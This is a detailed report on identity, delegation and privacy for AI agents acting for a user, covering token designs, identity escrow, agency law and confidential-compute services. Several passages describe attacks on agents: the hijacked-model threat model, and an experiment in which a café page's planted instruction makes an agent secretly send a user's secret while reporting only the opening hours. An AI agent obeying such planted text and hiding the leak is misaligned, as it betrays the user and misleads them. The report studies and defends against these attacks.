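This design does little to protect Ada's anonymity. The agent's token must include an identifier for her, and the outside service receives a request made with her own credential. The delegation server has information on who she is and what every agent does for her, and it must keep records of her consent for at least 90 days. It also holds the credentials of all its users, which makes it an attractive target for attackers.

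The designs compare as follows. An Internet-Draft expires after at most six months unless someone renews it, so the table gives the expiry date stated in each draft:

| Design | What the agent learns about the user | What the verifier learns | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange, Jones | Usually her identity, unless the server encrypts it | Usually her identity, unless the token uses a pseudonym | IETF standard since 2020 |
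| Authenticated delegation, South and colleagues | Depends on the token | A link to her digital identity | Research proposal |
| Human Delegation Provenance, Helixar | Nothing from a token without the personal section | A name or an arbitrary identifier | Individual draft, expiry date September 2026 |
| Delegation receipts, Nelson | A public key | A public key | Individual draft, expiry date November 2026 |
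| Policy engine, Red Hat | Nothing from a token | Her name and the whole chain | Company demonstration |
| Credential vault, Sweeney | An identifier | Her account with the service | Individual draft, expiry date January 2027 |

Other drafts may soon replace these. According to Sweeney, the IETF expanded the OAuth group's official scope in June 2026 to include agents that act for users, and several dozen individual drafts now address part of the problem.

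### Assuming that an attacker controls the model

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, test agent systems assuming an attacker controls everything the model outputs. A system passes if the agent still can't exceed the authority it received, can't use a stolen credential away from the machine it belongs to, and leaves a record of who delegated what. Both work for VotalAI, a company that sells software for controlling agents.

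They consider four attacks. Someone may trick an agent into misusing its legitimate authority, steal a token and replay it, use planted text to get an agent more permissions than its task needs, or take over a helper agent that has too much authority. From these they derive eight requirements:

- a cryptographic trail from every step back to a human grant
- authority that can only shrink
- tokens tied to their holder
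- short token lifetimes
- regular replacement of keys
- prompt revocation
- a complete audit log
- access decisions made outside the model

They consider the last one essential, because a hijacked model that controls access can simply grant it to itself.

They then examined the default settings of three popular toolkits for building agents. They ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model, and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three met any of the eight requirements, so a developer who adds nothing gets no protection. The toolkits aren't broken, since none is presented as a way to control authorisation. They also read the specification of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and found that it did better. It restricts each token to one server and has that server check the token outside the client's model, but it doesn't narrow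 authority as one agent delegates to another.

Dantuluri and Sundi also cite two studies by other researchers. One found that LangGraph and two other toolkits don't by default check the details of each action, such as a payment's recipient, before carrying it out. The other examined 7,973 public servers that use the Model Context Protocol, so it is better evidence about deployed systems than any reading of a specification. More than 40% of the servers offered tools without requiring a login, and all 119 that the researchers tested for flaws in their use of OAuth had at least one.

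Dantuluri and Sundi compared nine standards against their eight requirements and concluded that none meets them all. That is probably right, but some of their individual ratings are doubtful. Their two tables rate the Model Context Protocol differently on key replacement, revocation and auditing. Dantuluri and Sundi also give token exchange full marks for a trail back to a human grant, although the splicing report had argued six months earlier that the trail can be false.

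To show that existing methods can meet the requirements together, they wrote a program of about 160 lines that checks every tool call. It issues tokens much like macaroons, each tied to one agent. The program blocked all four attacks, resisted 11 attempts to break its design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised helper could carry out an average of 1.5 actions with the program and all 8,100 without it. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

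These numbers are less informative than they look. Random forgeries would fail against any properly used authentication code, so 200,000 failures are weak evidence about the rest of the design. The helper could reach all 8,100 actions without the program because Dantuluri and Sundi had given it an unrestricted token. They haven't tested the program with a real language model or released it. They report that a stolen token works if the thief can present the victim's machine identity, so the protection depends on how well the system verifies those identities.

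The claim that the program blocks the first attack has a more basic problem. Dantuluri and Sundi define this attack as tricking an agent into using authority it legitimately has. The 1.5 remaining actions are the helper's own task, so the program approves them even when an attacker has tricked the helper into taking them.

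## Whether the principal must be traceable

When an agent with a valid token buys the wrong thing, checking the token again won't settle who should bear the loss. Many people who work on agent identity conclude that somebody must be able to find the person behind the agent. Flanagan (2026) asks in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* why anyone wants to identify agents and what identifying them means for the people they act for. She wrote it after an IETF meeting in San Francisco that included an exploratory session on tracing delegation.

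Some people want every agent to be linked to an identifiable person. Others think proof of authority is enough, as long as each party in a chain can hold the next responsible. A compromise is to seal the principal's identity so that only a named third party can open it, under conditions agreed in advance.

### Linking every agent to a person

The case for making the principal traceable is that a seller who has lost money needs someone to claim it from, and that people are more careful if others can find them. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) argues that without reliable records of what agents do, policymakers can't assess risks or assign responsibility. The identity company Idemia, in a paper covered in Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*, wants an agent that buys things with no human present to be "provably bound to a verified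 human (or legal entity)".

Two industry coalitions give a more practical reason for traceability, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. Shops built their bot detection to block automation, so they can't tell a customer's agent from a malicious bot. The coalitions therefore want standards that bind each agent to the human who authorised it. But a shop can tell the two apart using a token that contains no name, so this reason supports proof of authority more than identification.

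Financial regulation already requires banks to establish who a customer is before opening an account. Under the "travel rule" of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, banks also have to send details of the payer and the payee along with a transfer. These rules are mainly meant to let investigators follow money, not to compensate sellers who lose out.

Estonia plans to give agents official identities, called AI ID codes. An advisory board agreed on the plan in June, according to the Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). The prime minister, Kristen Michal, said it must be clear who is acting for whom, with what rights, and who is ultimately responsible. A person could let an agent view data without changing it, or make payments up to a fixed amount. DigiconAsia lists enforcement, liability and timelines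 as unresolved. A related state project, RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, is preparing rules for agents that find information and submit applications in public services. It is hard to avoid naming the principal in such services, because a tax office, for example, can't process a declaration without knowing whose it is. There is less need to name the principal when an agent buys something like a railway ticket, which can be sold to anyone.

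China has gone further. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that the national standards body released seven documents on connecting agents in June 2026. One defines an identity code for agents and another covers identity management. The documents are guidance for now, but the standards body plans to make the identity code mandatory after pilots, and SESEC warns that every agent operating in China may then need one. Traceability is only part of the purpose, since an official page from the Digital China Summit (2026) also gives the cost of connecting agents from different vendors as a reason for the series. Whether an agent's code identifies its principal to a shop depends on who keeps the register and who may search it.

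A register of names also creates risks. Anyone who steals it learns which agents act for whom, and a criminal can register with somebody else's documents. Speakers at a panel reported in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* noted that identity documents have known problems with fraud and that national identity databases are sometimes breached. Frances Zelazny of the identity company Prove favored tying a biometric to each account. This makes it harder to use a stolen name, but the register then holds even more sensitive data.

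### Holding the next party responsible

In March 2026, Helixar presented its protocol on the mailing list of a credentials group at W3C, the web standards body, as an audit trail from an authorising human to every agent downstream. On the list, Sankarshan Mukhopadhyay suggested disclosing only part of the delegation chain when a service needs only proof of authorisation. Karp (2026), who had earlier argued for authorisation without identity in conventional programs, replied that delegators could protect privacy by using opaque identifiers. Each delegator could then hold its own delegate responsible without anyone revealing identities.

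An opaque identifier is a label that means something only to whoever assigned it. Suppose the railway grants travel authority to Ada's employer, which passes some of it on to "traveller 81". Only the employer can tell that traveller 81 is Ada. Ada then passes authority for one ticket to "errand 5", which only she can match to a particular agent. If the agent misuses its authority, the railway complains to the employer, the employer takes it up with Ada, and Ada takes it up with the company that runs the agent.

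The labels also help with revocation. Karp points out that withdrawing a grant in the middle of a chain takes more information than honouring a request. With them, the employer can tell the railway to stop honouring grants to traveller 81 without cutting off the rest of the staff.

This works best when the verifier is also the first delegator, as the railway is here. A hotel that accepts the railway's vouchers hasn't delegated anything, so it has no delegate to hold responsible. It would need a separate agreement making the railway answerable for guests who arrive with its vouchers. The method also depends on every party still existing and having something to lose. If Ada's employer goes bankrupt, the railway can't reach her.

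Ada would still not be anonymous to everyone. Her employer knows who she is, and a court could order it to identify her. Because the label is a pseudonym, it would also link her journeys unless the employer changed it for each trip.

### Sealing the identity

In 1998 Joe Kilian and Erez Petrank proposed what they called identity escrow. The customer doesn't give the shop her identity, but gives it something from which an authorised third party can work out her identity, along with a guarantee that this will succeed. For Ada's ticket it would work like this:

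1. A certifier, such as a bank, checks Ada's passport and signs a credential that contains her customer number.
2. An opener, chosen in advance, publishes a public key and keeps the matching private key.
3. Ada's phone encrypts her customer number with the opener's public key. It also makes a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted number is the one in a credential signed by the certifier.
4. The agent gives the railway the encrypted number and the proof along with its request. The railway checks the proof and keeps both with the record of the sale.
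5. If there is a dispute, the railway sends them to the opener with its evidence. If the agreed conditions are met, the opener decrypts the number.

The phone makes the proof, so the agent doesn't need to know the number either. Without a proof, Ada could encrypt a made-up number and nobody would notice until the dispute.

One suitable method of encryption is ElGamal. In this small example, all results are remainders after division by 23, and Ada's customer number is 4:

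```
opener's keys    private x = 3     public h = 2^3 = 8
encode number    m = 2^4 = 16
seal             random r = 2      a = 2^r = 4     b = m × h^r = 12
open             m = b / a^x = 12 / 18 = 16
```

The railway stores 4 and 12. If the phone picks *r* = 5 for the next purchase, the same customer number produces 9 and 3. With numbers of realistic size, the railway can't match the two sales. The zero-knowledge proof shows that the phone has an *r* and a customer number that produce *a* and *b*, and that the certifier signed that customer number.

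The opener can also prove that it has opened the seal correctly by showing that the same secret *x* turns 2 into *h* and *a* into *b*/*m*, without revealing *x*. It therefore can't blame a different customer unless whoever keeps the register of customer numbers changes the entry.

ElGamal lets anyone turn one sealed identity into another for the same person by multiplying *a* by 2^s and *b* by h^s. A curious railway could use this to disguise the seal from a harmless purchase and attach it to a false complaint. To prevent this, the proof has to cover the details of the purchase, and the opener has to check that proof before decrypting.

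### When the opener fails

The encryption doesn't enforce the conditions for opening. A dishonest opener can decrypt any sealed identity it obtains, and neither Ada nor the railway could tell. It can also protect a friend by refusing to open a seal it should open.

An honest opener may still have to obey a court or a government, so the conditions Ada agreed to are only as strong as the law where the opener operates. A later government could change that law, and the change would affect purchases she had already made.

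A breach is worse in one respect, because whoever steals *x* can open every identity ever sealed with that key. The thief also needs the sealed identities, which the railway has, and the register that matches customer numbers to names. But replacing the key afterwards protects only later purchases.

Several openers can share the key so that, for example, any three of five must cooperate to open a seal. One corrupt opener then can't open a seal alone, but the railway has no redress if three of the five lose their shares. The openers could also use a new key every month and destroy the old one once the deadline for complaints has passed. After that, even a court can't get the name from a seal made with the old key, unless somebody kept a copy of that key.

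### Who is bound when the principal has no name

Commerce has long included agents who don't say whom they act for, such as a buyer who bids at an auction for a client. US courts often rely on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute. These are its usual rules for an agent who makes a contract within its authority:

| Principal | What the seller knows | Who is bound |
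|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | That the agent acts for someone, and for whom | Principal and seller |
| Unidentified | That the agent acts for someone, but not for whom | Principal, seller and agent |
| Undisclosed | Neither, so the agent seems to act for itself | Principal, seller and agent |

The parties can agree otherwise, and under English law the agent of an unnamed principal is less likely to be bound. If Ada's agent presents a token that proves it was granted authority but doesn't name her, she is an unidentified principal. If the agent looks like an ordinary customer buying for itself, she is an undisclosed principal.

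Ada is bound by the contract in all three cases, even when she is anonymous. The cases differ in whether the seller can also claim from the agent. A seller who doesn't know the principal can sue the agent, which gives the agent a good reason to name the principal. An agent that claims authority it doesn't have is normally liable for that too.

Neither claim works against software, which has no money and can't be a party to a lawsuit. The *Restatement* treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows programs to form contracts that no person has reviewed, but it doesn't make the programs liable. The seller of Ada's ticket would therefore have a valid contract with someone it can't find.

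The company that operates the agent could take over the human agent's role. It would promise sellers that it will be liable for purchases by unnamed customers, and would recover its losses from those customers. The seller would then have someone to sue without learning the principal's name. Without such a promise, the operator won't necessarily be liable, because providing a tool doesn't by itself make a company a party to every contract its customers use the tool to make.

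Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer on the panel that Biometric Update covered, said that protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations. The panel also heard that the law of delegation developed around human representatives such as real estate agents. The American Arbitration Association has helped launch the Legal Context Protocol, which lets an agent find a seller's legal terms and dispute procedure. According to Biometric Update, the protocol is meant to complement others that establish who acted. An arbitrator's decision still has to be enforced against someone, or against money already deposited.

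### One disputed ticket

Suppose Ada's agent uses its valid token to buy a 95-euro ticket to the wrong city. The grant didn't name a destination. Ada says she never asked for this ticket and wants her money back.

The railway already has the money from Ada's prepaid voucher, so it doesn't need to find her. She can show that the voucher is hers without giving her name, because her phone still has the original tag, which the agent never received. She would probably still be bound by the purchase, since it was within the terms she set and the railway had reason to rely on them. Her complaint is against the agent's operator, and she knows who that is. Neither linking the agent to her name nor opening a sealed identity would add anything here.

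Now suppose the railway had sold the ticket on credit and Ada refuses to pay. If it has her name, it can send her a bill. But she may answer that a colleague used her unlocked laptop, and a valid signature can't disprove that. Dominic Forrest of iProov, which sells face verification, similarly says that a passkey or password alone can't show whether the human or the agent gave the approval. His company's software checks for a live face when someone approves an action. That would be better evidence of whether Ada or her colleague approved the purchase, although someone could still approve a purchase without reading it.

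With opaque identifiers, the railway would bill Ada's employer, which could recover the 95 euros from her. If there is no employer or other intermediary, the railway has nobody to bill. With a sealed identity, whoever can open it must first decide whether one unpaid ticket meets the conditions for opening it. If it does, the railway gets her name and faces the same argument about the laptop. Either way, suing may cost more than the ticket.

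Requiring payment in advance avoids all of this for small purchases. It doesn't help if an agent does more damage than its deposit covers, for example by breaking into the booking system. The case for tracing the principal is much stronger in that case, but a principal who planned the attack is the least likely to have registered under their own name.

### What NIST heard

The US standards institute, NIST, consulted on these questions in 2026. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* in February and took comments until 2 April. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* describes the original proposal as a demonstration for businesses. The centre received about 650 responses by email and decided to look at consumer uses as well.

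NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August post based on the comments, reports that people commonly give agents their own passwords. The service's operator then can't tell who did what, which is a particular problem in finance and health care, where nobody should be able to deny a transaction later. The post recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of "the user or system operating the agent". Consumer agents are harder to handle, according to the post, because a business has little control over an agent that a customer brings and may not be able to distinguish it from a human. Asking people to approve every step isn't a reliable substitute, since they start clicking "allow" without thinking.

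Respondents suggested a range of existing protocols and tools for tracing actions from one organisation to another. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said most of the community preferred to develop current standards rather than start again. These are the opinions of people who chose to respond, and they don't show that the tools work across organisations.

In October NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for every agent to be traceable to whoever launched it and for a record of its actions that the agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet all ten.

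The problem with shared passwords is a good reason to give agents their own credentials, but it doesn't show that a shop needs to know the principal's name. "Whoever launched it" might also mean the operator. A record that led the railway to the operator could then be enough, and the operator would hold the link to Ada.

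## Services that promise to forget the user, and how far that can be checked

Ada's tokens can hide her name from the railway, but her agent's language model usually runs on a company's servers. The company can see her instructions, the network address they came from and, in most cases, the account she used. Encrypting the connection protects the instructions only in transit, because they must be decrypted before the model can process them.

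Apple, Meta and Google each run a service designed to answer such requests without letting the company read or keep them. Ada can't watch a distant server delete her data, but her phone may be able to check which software the server is running. Much of the evidence that these services forget their users depends on that check.

### How a server proves what it is running

Remote attestation needs a processor that can isolate a program from the rest of the machine, including from its administrator. The isolated area is a trusted execution environment. The processor also holds a signing key that its manufacturer has certified. A connection typically works like this:

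1. When the server starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it is loading. This hash is the measurement.
2. Ada's phone sends a nonce.
3. The software in the isolated area makes a new key pair.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the version of its own firmware, and a hash that covers the new public key and the nonce.
5. The phone checks the signature against the manufacturer's root key and compares the measurement with a published list of approved software.
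6. If everything matches, the phone encrypts Ada's request so that only the holder of the new private key can read it.

Each item in the report blocks a particular attack. The nonce prevents replays, as it does in proof of possession. Without the public key in the report, an attacker could fetch a genuine report from a real server and send it to Ada with the attacker's own key. The firmware version lets the phone reject anything below a minimum version, since older versions may have known flaws.

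A modern server runs too much software to measure in one step. In Meta's service, the processor measures a first layer, which includes the core of the operating system. That layer contains the expected hash of the next layer and checks that the hashes match before loading it. The later layers check the application in a similar way, and the phone receives evidence for every layer.

### What a matching measurement leaves open

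A match shows which code the server loaded, but not that the code is correct. If an approved program has a line that copies every request to a log, the server will still produce a valid report. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) points out that running software in an isolated area doesn't restrict what it sends over the network or writes to disk. Users therefore need evidence about how the program behaves as well as a report that identifies it.

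To check a claim of erasure, somebody has to read the program and conclude that nothing in it stores a request or sends it elsewhere. Attestation then shows that Ada's server runs the same program. The reader's conclusion may still be wrong, because even careful readers miss mistakes in large programs.

The readers also have to connect the code they read to the measurement. A compiler turns the source code into a binary file that the machine can run, and the measurement is a hash of that binary. If the build is reproducible, anyone who compiles the source gets the same file and can check its hash against the measurement. If it isn't, readers have to take the company's word that the binary was built from that source, or examine the binary itself, which is slower and makes a small hidden change easier to miss.

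### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service for requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Its servers use Apple's own chips and a stripped-down version of the iPhone's operating system. A request passes through these stages:

1. The phone attaches a single-use credential with a blind signature, so the service can't tell which authorised user sent the request.
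2. A relay run by another company passes the request on without the phone's network address. The relay knows the address but can't read the request.
3. Apple's load balancer proposes a small group of servers. It sees only limited details, such as which model the request needs.
4. The phone checks the certificates and measurements of those servers and encrypts the request for them alone.
5. One server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

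Apple says the service keeps no user data in any form after it sends the answer, not even for debugging. The program that runs the model deletes the data when it finishes. The server also periodically discards and replaces the areas of memory that handle user data, in case something remains there. The security chip generates new encryption keys for the disk at every restart and never saves the old ones, so anything a program writes to the disk by mistake is readable only until the next restart.

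Apple also left out the tools that administrators normally use to look inside a server. Nobody can log in remotely, and the server has no general-purpose logging. The only log entries and statistics that can leave the machine are those Apple has defined and reviewed in advance.

Because a phone encrypts each request for only a small group of servers, an attacker who takes over one server can decrypt only some of the requests. If there were 1,000 servers and each request were encrypted for five of them, spread evenly, the hacked server could decrypt 1 request in 200. The attacker also couldn't steer Ada's requests to that server, because the load balancer doesn't know which ones are hers.

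Apple publishes the measurements of all the code on these servers in an append-only log, and a phone sends nothing to a server whose measurement isn't there. Apple promises to release every software image within 90 days of logging it or when an update becomes available, whichever is sooner. A harmful version could therefore handle requests for weeks before outsiders could examine it, although the log would keep a record of it.

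Researchers receive the measured binaries and a program for running them on a Mac. Apple releases only part of the security-critical source code, so researchers have to work out much of the system's behaviour from machine code. They also have to trust the hardware. Apple designs the chips and certifies the servers, so a phone couldn't recognise a chip that Apple had built to sign false reports.

### Meta's Private Processing

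Private Processing lets WhatsApp users have a model summarise their unread messages or suggest wording. When announcing it, Meta (2025) promised that independent researchers would be able to verify the system continuously. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, last revised October 2026) explains how it works.

The sequence resembles Apple's, but Meta depends more on other companies. AMD makes the main processors and Nvidia the graphics processors that run the models. The content-delivery company Fastly operates the relay, and Cloudflare keeps the log of approved software. Meta therefore can't simply sign a false report with its own key, but it doesn't try to prevent attacks that involve collusion with its hardware suppliers.

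Cloudflare's log is a signed list without the chained hashes that let readers of other logs detect changes to the history. Even chained hashes don't stop an operator from showing different histories to different readers. Shiina and colleagues explain that detecting this normally requires independent witnesses or readers who compare what they see. Ada's phone therefore relies on Cloudflare to leave past entries unchanged and show every reader the same list.

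The program that coordinates requests has no access to a database, and the model server discards its intermediate results at the end of each request. The user's phone stores the earlier conversation and sends it again with each new request, so the user keeps the record, as with the sealed tickets described earlier.

Apple publishes its binaries for anyone, whereas Meta releases them only to "eligible researchers". Meta also keeps private its models and system prompts, which are the standing instructions to the model. Researchers can look for code that stores messages, but they can't check what Meta has told the model to do with them. If Ada's agent ran on such a service, the service's operator could instruct it to prefer trains that earn a commission, and researchers wouldn't find that instruction in the binaries.

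The relay hides the user's network address while the phone is being assigned a server, but some features then send their requests directly, which may reveal the address to Meta. Meta would then learn that someone at that address was using the service, and when, but the contents stay encrypted.

Users can turn on reports that show what their phone sent and what evidence the server supplied. An expert could later use a report to check a particular session.

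### What auditors found at Meta

*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, by Hess, Hussain and colleagues at Trail of Bits (2025), examined the system before its launch. The company's summary, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues: eight of high severity, four medium, four low and twelve informational. The security company NCC Group (2025) also spent 115 person-days on the message summaries. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, NCC Group's report contains 21 vulnerabilities, which brings the total for the two reviews to 49.

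Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains four of the most serious faults. In each case an attacker, such as a dishonest employee, could have gained access to messages while phones went on accepting the server's report:

- The server loaded some settings after the processor had taken the measurement. An insider could have used them to make it run extra code.
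- The measurement left out the tables that tell an operating system what hardware is present. A dishonest host could have invented devices with access to protected memory.
- The phone accepted the firmware's own statement of its version. It should have checked AMD's signed certificate, because compromised firmware can lie.
- The report contained no nonce. An attacker who broke into one server once could have saved its report and keys and used them to run a fake server indefinitely.

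Meta fixed all four. Of the 28 issues, it resolved 16 completely and four partly before launch. It chose not to fix the other eight, all of low or informational severity, and explained why. Trail of Bits attributes the faults to the implementation rather than the basic idea, and expects other companies to repeat them.

The auditors also found that Meta could have recognised individual users by giving them unique public keys, the risk already described for blind signatures. Meta could have done this with both the keys that check anonymous credentials and the keys that encrypt requests for its gateway. Phones now get these keys from Fastly, which is supposed to prevent Meta from choosing a different key for each user.

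The lack of reproducible builds was another high-severity finding. In April 2026 Trail of Bits reported that Meta had made progress but full reproducibility remained difficult. In its October white paper, Meta offers researchers binaries and a way to run them in conditions close to those of the live service. The paper doesn't describe how they could rebuild those binaries from source code, so the problem probably remains.

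The white paper describes other changes that match items on the auditors' list. Software approvals now expire, and the servers load models in a format that can't contain executable code. These are Meta's own descriptions, and an outside test would be stronger evidence.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Like the other two companies, Google uses anonymous tokens and outside relays and promises to keep data only as long as it needs to answer. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes how Google combines AMD-based isolated areas with its own AI chips. The main difference is that Google itself checks the server's measurement.

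*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports NCC Group's 100-person-day review of Google's system and explains the chain of trust. The phone's software contains a public key, and a Google service called Keystore holds the matching private key. Keystore uses the private key on behalf of a server only if the server has a token from Borg Prime, which schedules work in Google's data centres. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation report. The phone can therefore confirm that Google accepted the server, but it doesn't compare the server's measurement with a public list.

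Anderson and colleagues conclude that this protects users well against rogue employees, but not against a decision by Google as a whole. For example, the company could have Borg Prime authorise a modified server that sends a copy of each request elsewhere. They think some power of this kind is unavoidable, because whoever builds the hardware can add a way to extract data. In theory, a model could compute on encrypted data, or several companies could each process an unreadable part of the request. Current methods can handle simple tasks, such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

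That argument applies better to the hardware than to Borg Prime. Apple also builds its own chips, but its phones check measurements against a public log, so a change to the software leaves public evidence even if a change to a chip wouldn't. Google publishes hashes of its binaries and plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence, but at the time of the audit, only Google and the auditors it admitted to its internal systems could verify the service.

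The audit also shows how hard it is to gather evidence that a company keeps no data. When a program crashes, the system may save a copy of its memory, which could contain Ada's request. Google showed over a shared screen that three programs left no such copy when they crashed. The auditors lacked the access to check this and had to trust Google's internal tools. They also couldn't confirm that these were the only programs that handled users' raw data. Developers could still read the programs' error messages, and the auditors advised Google to demonstrate that these never contained private data. Google replied that its software already removes private data from the messages.

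The audit of Google's service produced eleven findings, three of medium risk, four low and four informational. These were fewer and milder than the findings at Meta, but that doesn't show Google's service is safer. The audit excluded Google's AMD-based platform, and several of the worst faults at Meta were in how it had set up its AMD servers.

| Service | Who makes the processors | Who checks the measurement | What outsiders can inspect |
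|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute | Apple | The user's device | All production binaries and some source code |
| Private Processing | AMD and Nvidia | The user's device | Binaries, for eligible researchers |
| Private AI Compute | AMD and Google | Google | Hashes of binaries, and more for auditors whom Google admits |

*Private AI* (Sun and Guzzo, 2026) presents a similar service from TikTok, which published the service's source code in December 2025. Open source code makes review easier, but reviewers still need a reproducible build to show that a running server uses that code.

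### Attackers who can touch the server

Attestation is reliable only if the secrets inside the processor stay secret. In 2025 researchers with physical access to servers defeated the protections of AMD and Intel processors and of Nvidia's system for confidential AI computing, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The manufacturers had never promised that their products would resist every attack of this kind. Trail of Bits notes that AMD's protection doesn't fully cover advanced physical attacks.

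Physical attacks matter for these services because the company that promises not to look at users' data also controls the building that houses the machines. The isolated area keeps out an administrator working remotely, but Ada depends on locks, guards and procedures to stop one who has tools and time beside the machine. Her phone can't check any of those protections.

An attacker who extracted a processor's signing key could sign a report with any measurement, including that of approved software, for a machine that was running something else. A nonce wouldn't help, because the attacker could sign each new one. To limit the damage, Meta records the identities of its authorised machines in the public log. A key from a processor the attacker had bought should then be useless, and the attacker would need access to one of Meta's own.

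Apple photographs the components of each server at high resolution during manufacture, seals the machine and activates a tamper switch. Its staff check the hardware again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. Apple still assumes a skilled attacker might get past these checks, which is one reason it prevents anyone from directing a particular person's requests to a particular server.

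In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty methods for governing AI systems while they run, including ways to verify what a provider is doing. Ansari found none of them adequate against a provider with the resources of a state.

### Matching requests by their timing

Even if the hardware is secure and the software deletes everything, somebody might still work out who sent a request. Anderson and colleagues found that timing could identify users of Google's service. The phone first proves to one server that it is a genuine device and gets a blindly signed token, which it then presents to another server. If only one phone asked for a token just before a request arrived, the request almost certainly came from that phone, despite the blind signature.

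Collecting tokens hours in advance would normally break this link. But in Google's system, the phone also needs a token from the first server that includes a nonce from the second. It therefore has to visit the first server between two events that the second server can observe, which narrows the search.

A busy service offers some protection. If a million people use it and 300 of them ask for a token in the relevant few seconds, Ada is one of 300 candidates. This protection weakens if the attacker can tell that a second request came from the same person, perhaps because both had the same unusual size. If that request also has 300 candidates, the attacker can compare the two lists. Assuming people use the service independently of one another, the expected number of others on both lists is 300 × 300 / 1,000,000, or 0.09, so Ada is probably the only person on both.

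The size of a request is easy to observe because Google doesn't pad messages to a standard length before encrypting them. The auditors give the example of a user who regularly uploads large documents. Over time Google could connect that person's logins with the large requests that follow them.

The auditors rated the timing problem a medium risk with low exploitability, since an attacker needs privileged access to the network and has to pick one user out of heavy traffic. They nevertheless called timing attacks the most prominent risk to users' privacy, partly because a single insider could attempt one and would be unlikely to be caught. Google called the risk theoretical and said the number of users makes it hard to match requests with people. It was developing a fix in November 2025.

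A relay can also fail to protect users if its operator cooperates with the company providing the service. Cloudflare and Fastly run Google's relays and know which address each connection came from, while Google can read what arrives if it breaks its own protections, so together they could identify a user. The auditors think a court order is the most likely way for this to happen. Apple's and Meta's services depend on the same separation between relay operator and service provider.

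### What the request itself reveals

None of these measures changes what Ada writes, and her itinerary alone may identify her, for example if she is the only traveller from her village on a Friday evening. Anderson and colleagues regard this risk as unavoidable because the server has to process what she writes.

Facts that each apply to many people can also identify her in combination. Suppose a service has 1,000 users. Ada's request shows that she travels from a station that 1 in 50 of them use, which leaves 20 people. It also shows that she needs a wheelchair space, as 1 in 20 of the users do. If the two facts are independent, they leave about one person:

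```
1,000 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 1
```

On average, one user besides Ada also fits, and the chance that nobody else does is about 37%. A third independent fact that applies to 1 in 10 users raises that chance to about 90%.

Facts about people often aren't independent. If the station is next to a rehabilitation clinic and half the people who use it need a wheelchair space, the first two facts leave ten people instead of one. Ada is harder to identify than simple multiplication suggests if the facts about her often occur together, and easier if they rarely do.

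Besides personal details, a text's spelling, favourite phrases and mix of languages can narrow the list of possible authors. A language model can pick up these clues from ordinary prose without anyone first sorting them into categories. Ada's agent is built on such a model, so it may be able to infer who its principal is even if nobody tells it her name and its credential reveals nothing. A service that forgets would erase the inference afterwards, but couldn't prevent the agent from acting on it while it worked.

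The contents matter more when an agent has to contact other services. Meta's model can search the web, and its queries leave the isolated area unencrypted, passing through Meta's ordinary systems to a search company. Meta removes the user's identity and allows at most five queries per prompt, each up to 100 characters. Users can see the queries and turn the feature off. But a query about step-free access at a small station on a Friday evening fits well within 100 characters and contains most of the information used in the calculation above.

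Meta also says that planted instructions can't expose a user's data to outsiders, because features built on Private Processing don't share data with anyone else. That can't be quite right for features that search the web, since Meta cites the risk of planted instructions as one reason for limiting the number of queries.

Shiina and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an agent running on attested hardware. A user told the agent an invented secret, asked it not to share the secret, and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to send the secret to another address without mentioning it. The agent sent the secret and told the user only the opening hours.

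Their system, CORDE, makes sure the user can find out about such a leak, but doesn't prevent it. Before any of the user's data leaves the isolated area, the software records exactly what it will send, to whom and why. A separate attested service keeps these records in an append-only log, and the software sends the data only after this service confirms the entry. In a test with frequent calls to outside services, this made tasks take 0.44% longer.

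The phone also has to confirm that the agent writes to the same log the user will later read. Otherwise a provider could run two logs, both with the correct software, and show the user the one that doesn't record the leak.

CORDE forgets less about the user than the other services promise to. Ada can read the log entries about her data only if the log keeps them after her request has finished and the system recognises her when she returns. Shiina and colleagues assume a login system that identifies users correctly. A service-specific pseudonym might be enough to recognise her, but the log would still hold an encrypted history of what her agent had disclosed.

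## Experiments on authorised agents that serve someone else

Suppose Ada's agent has no stored key for checking Thursday's message about a later train. It might question the sender instead, as a bank clerk does on the telephone, but the clerk can check the replies because the bank has the right answers on file. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) tested what language models do when they have no stored answers to check against.

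### A test that the model sets and marks itself

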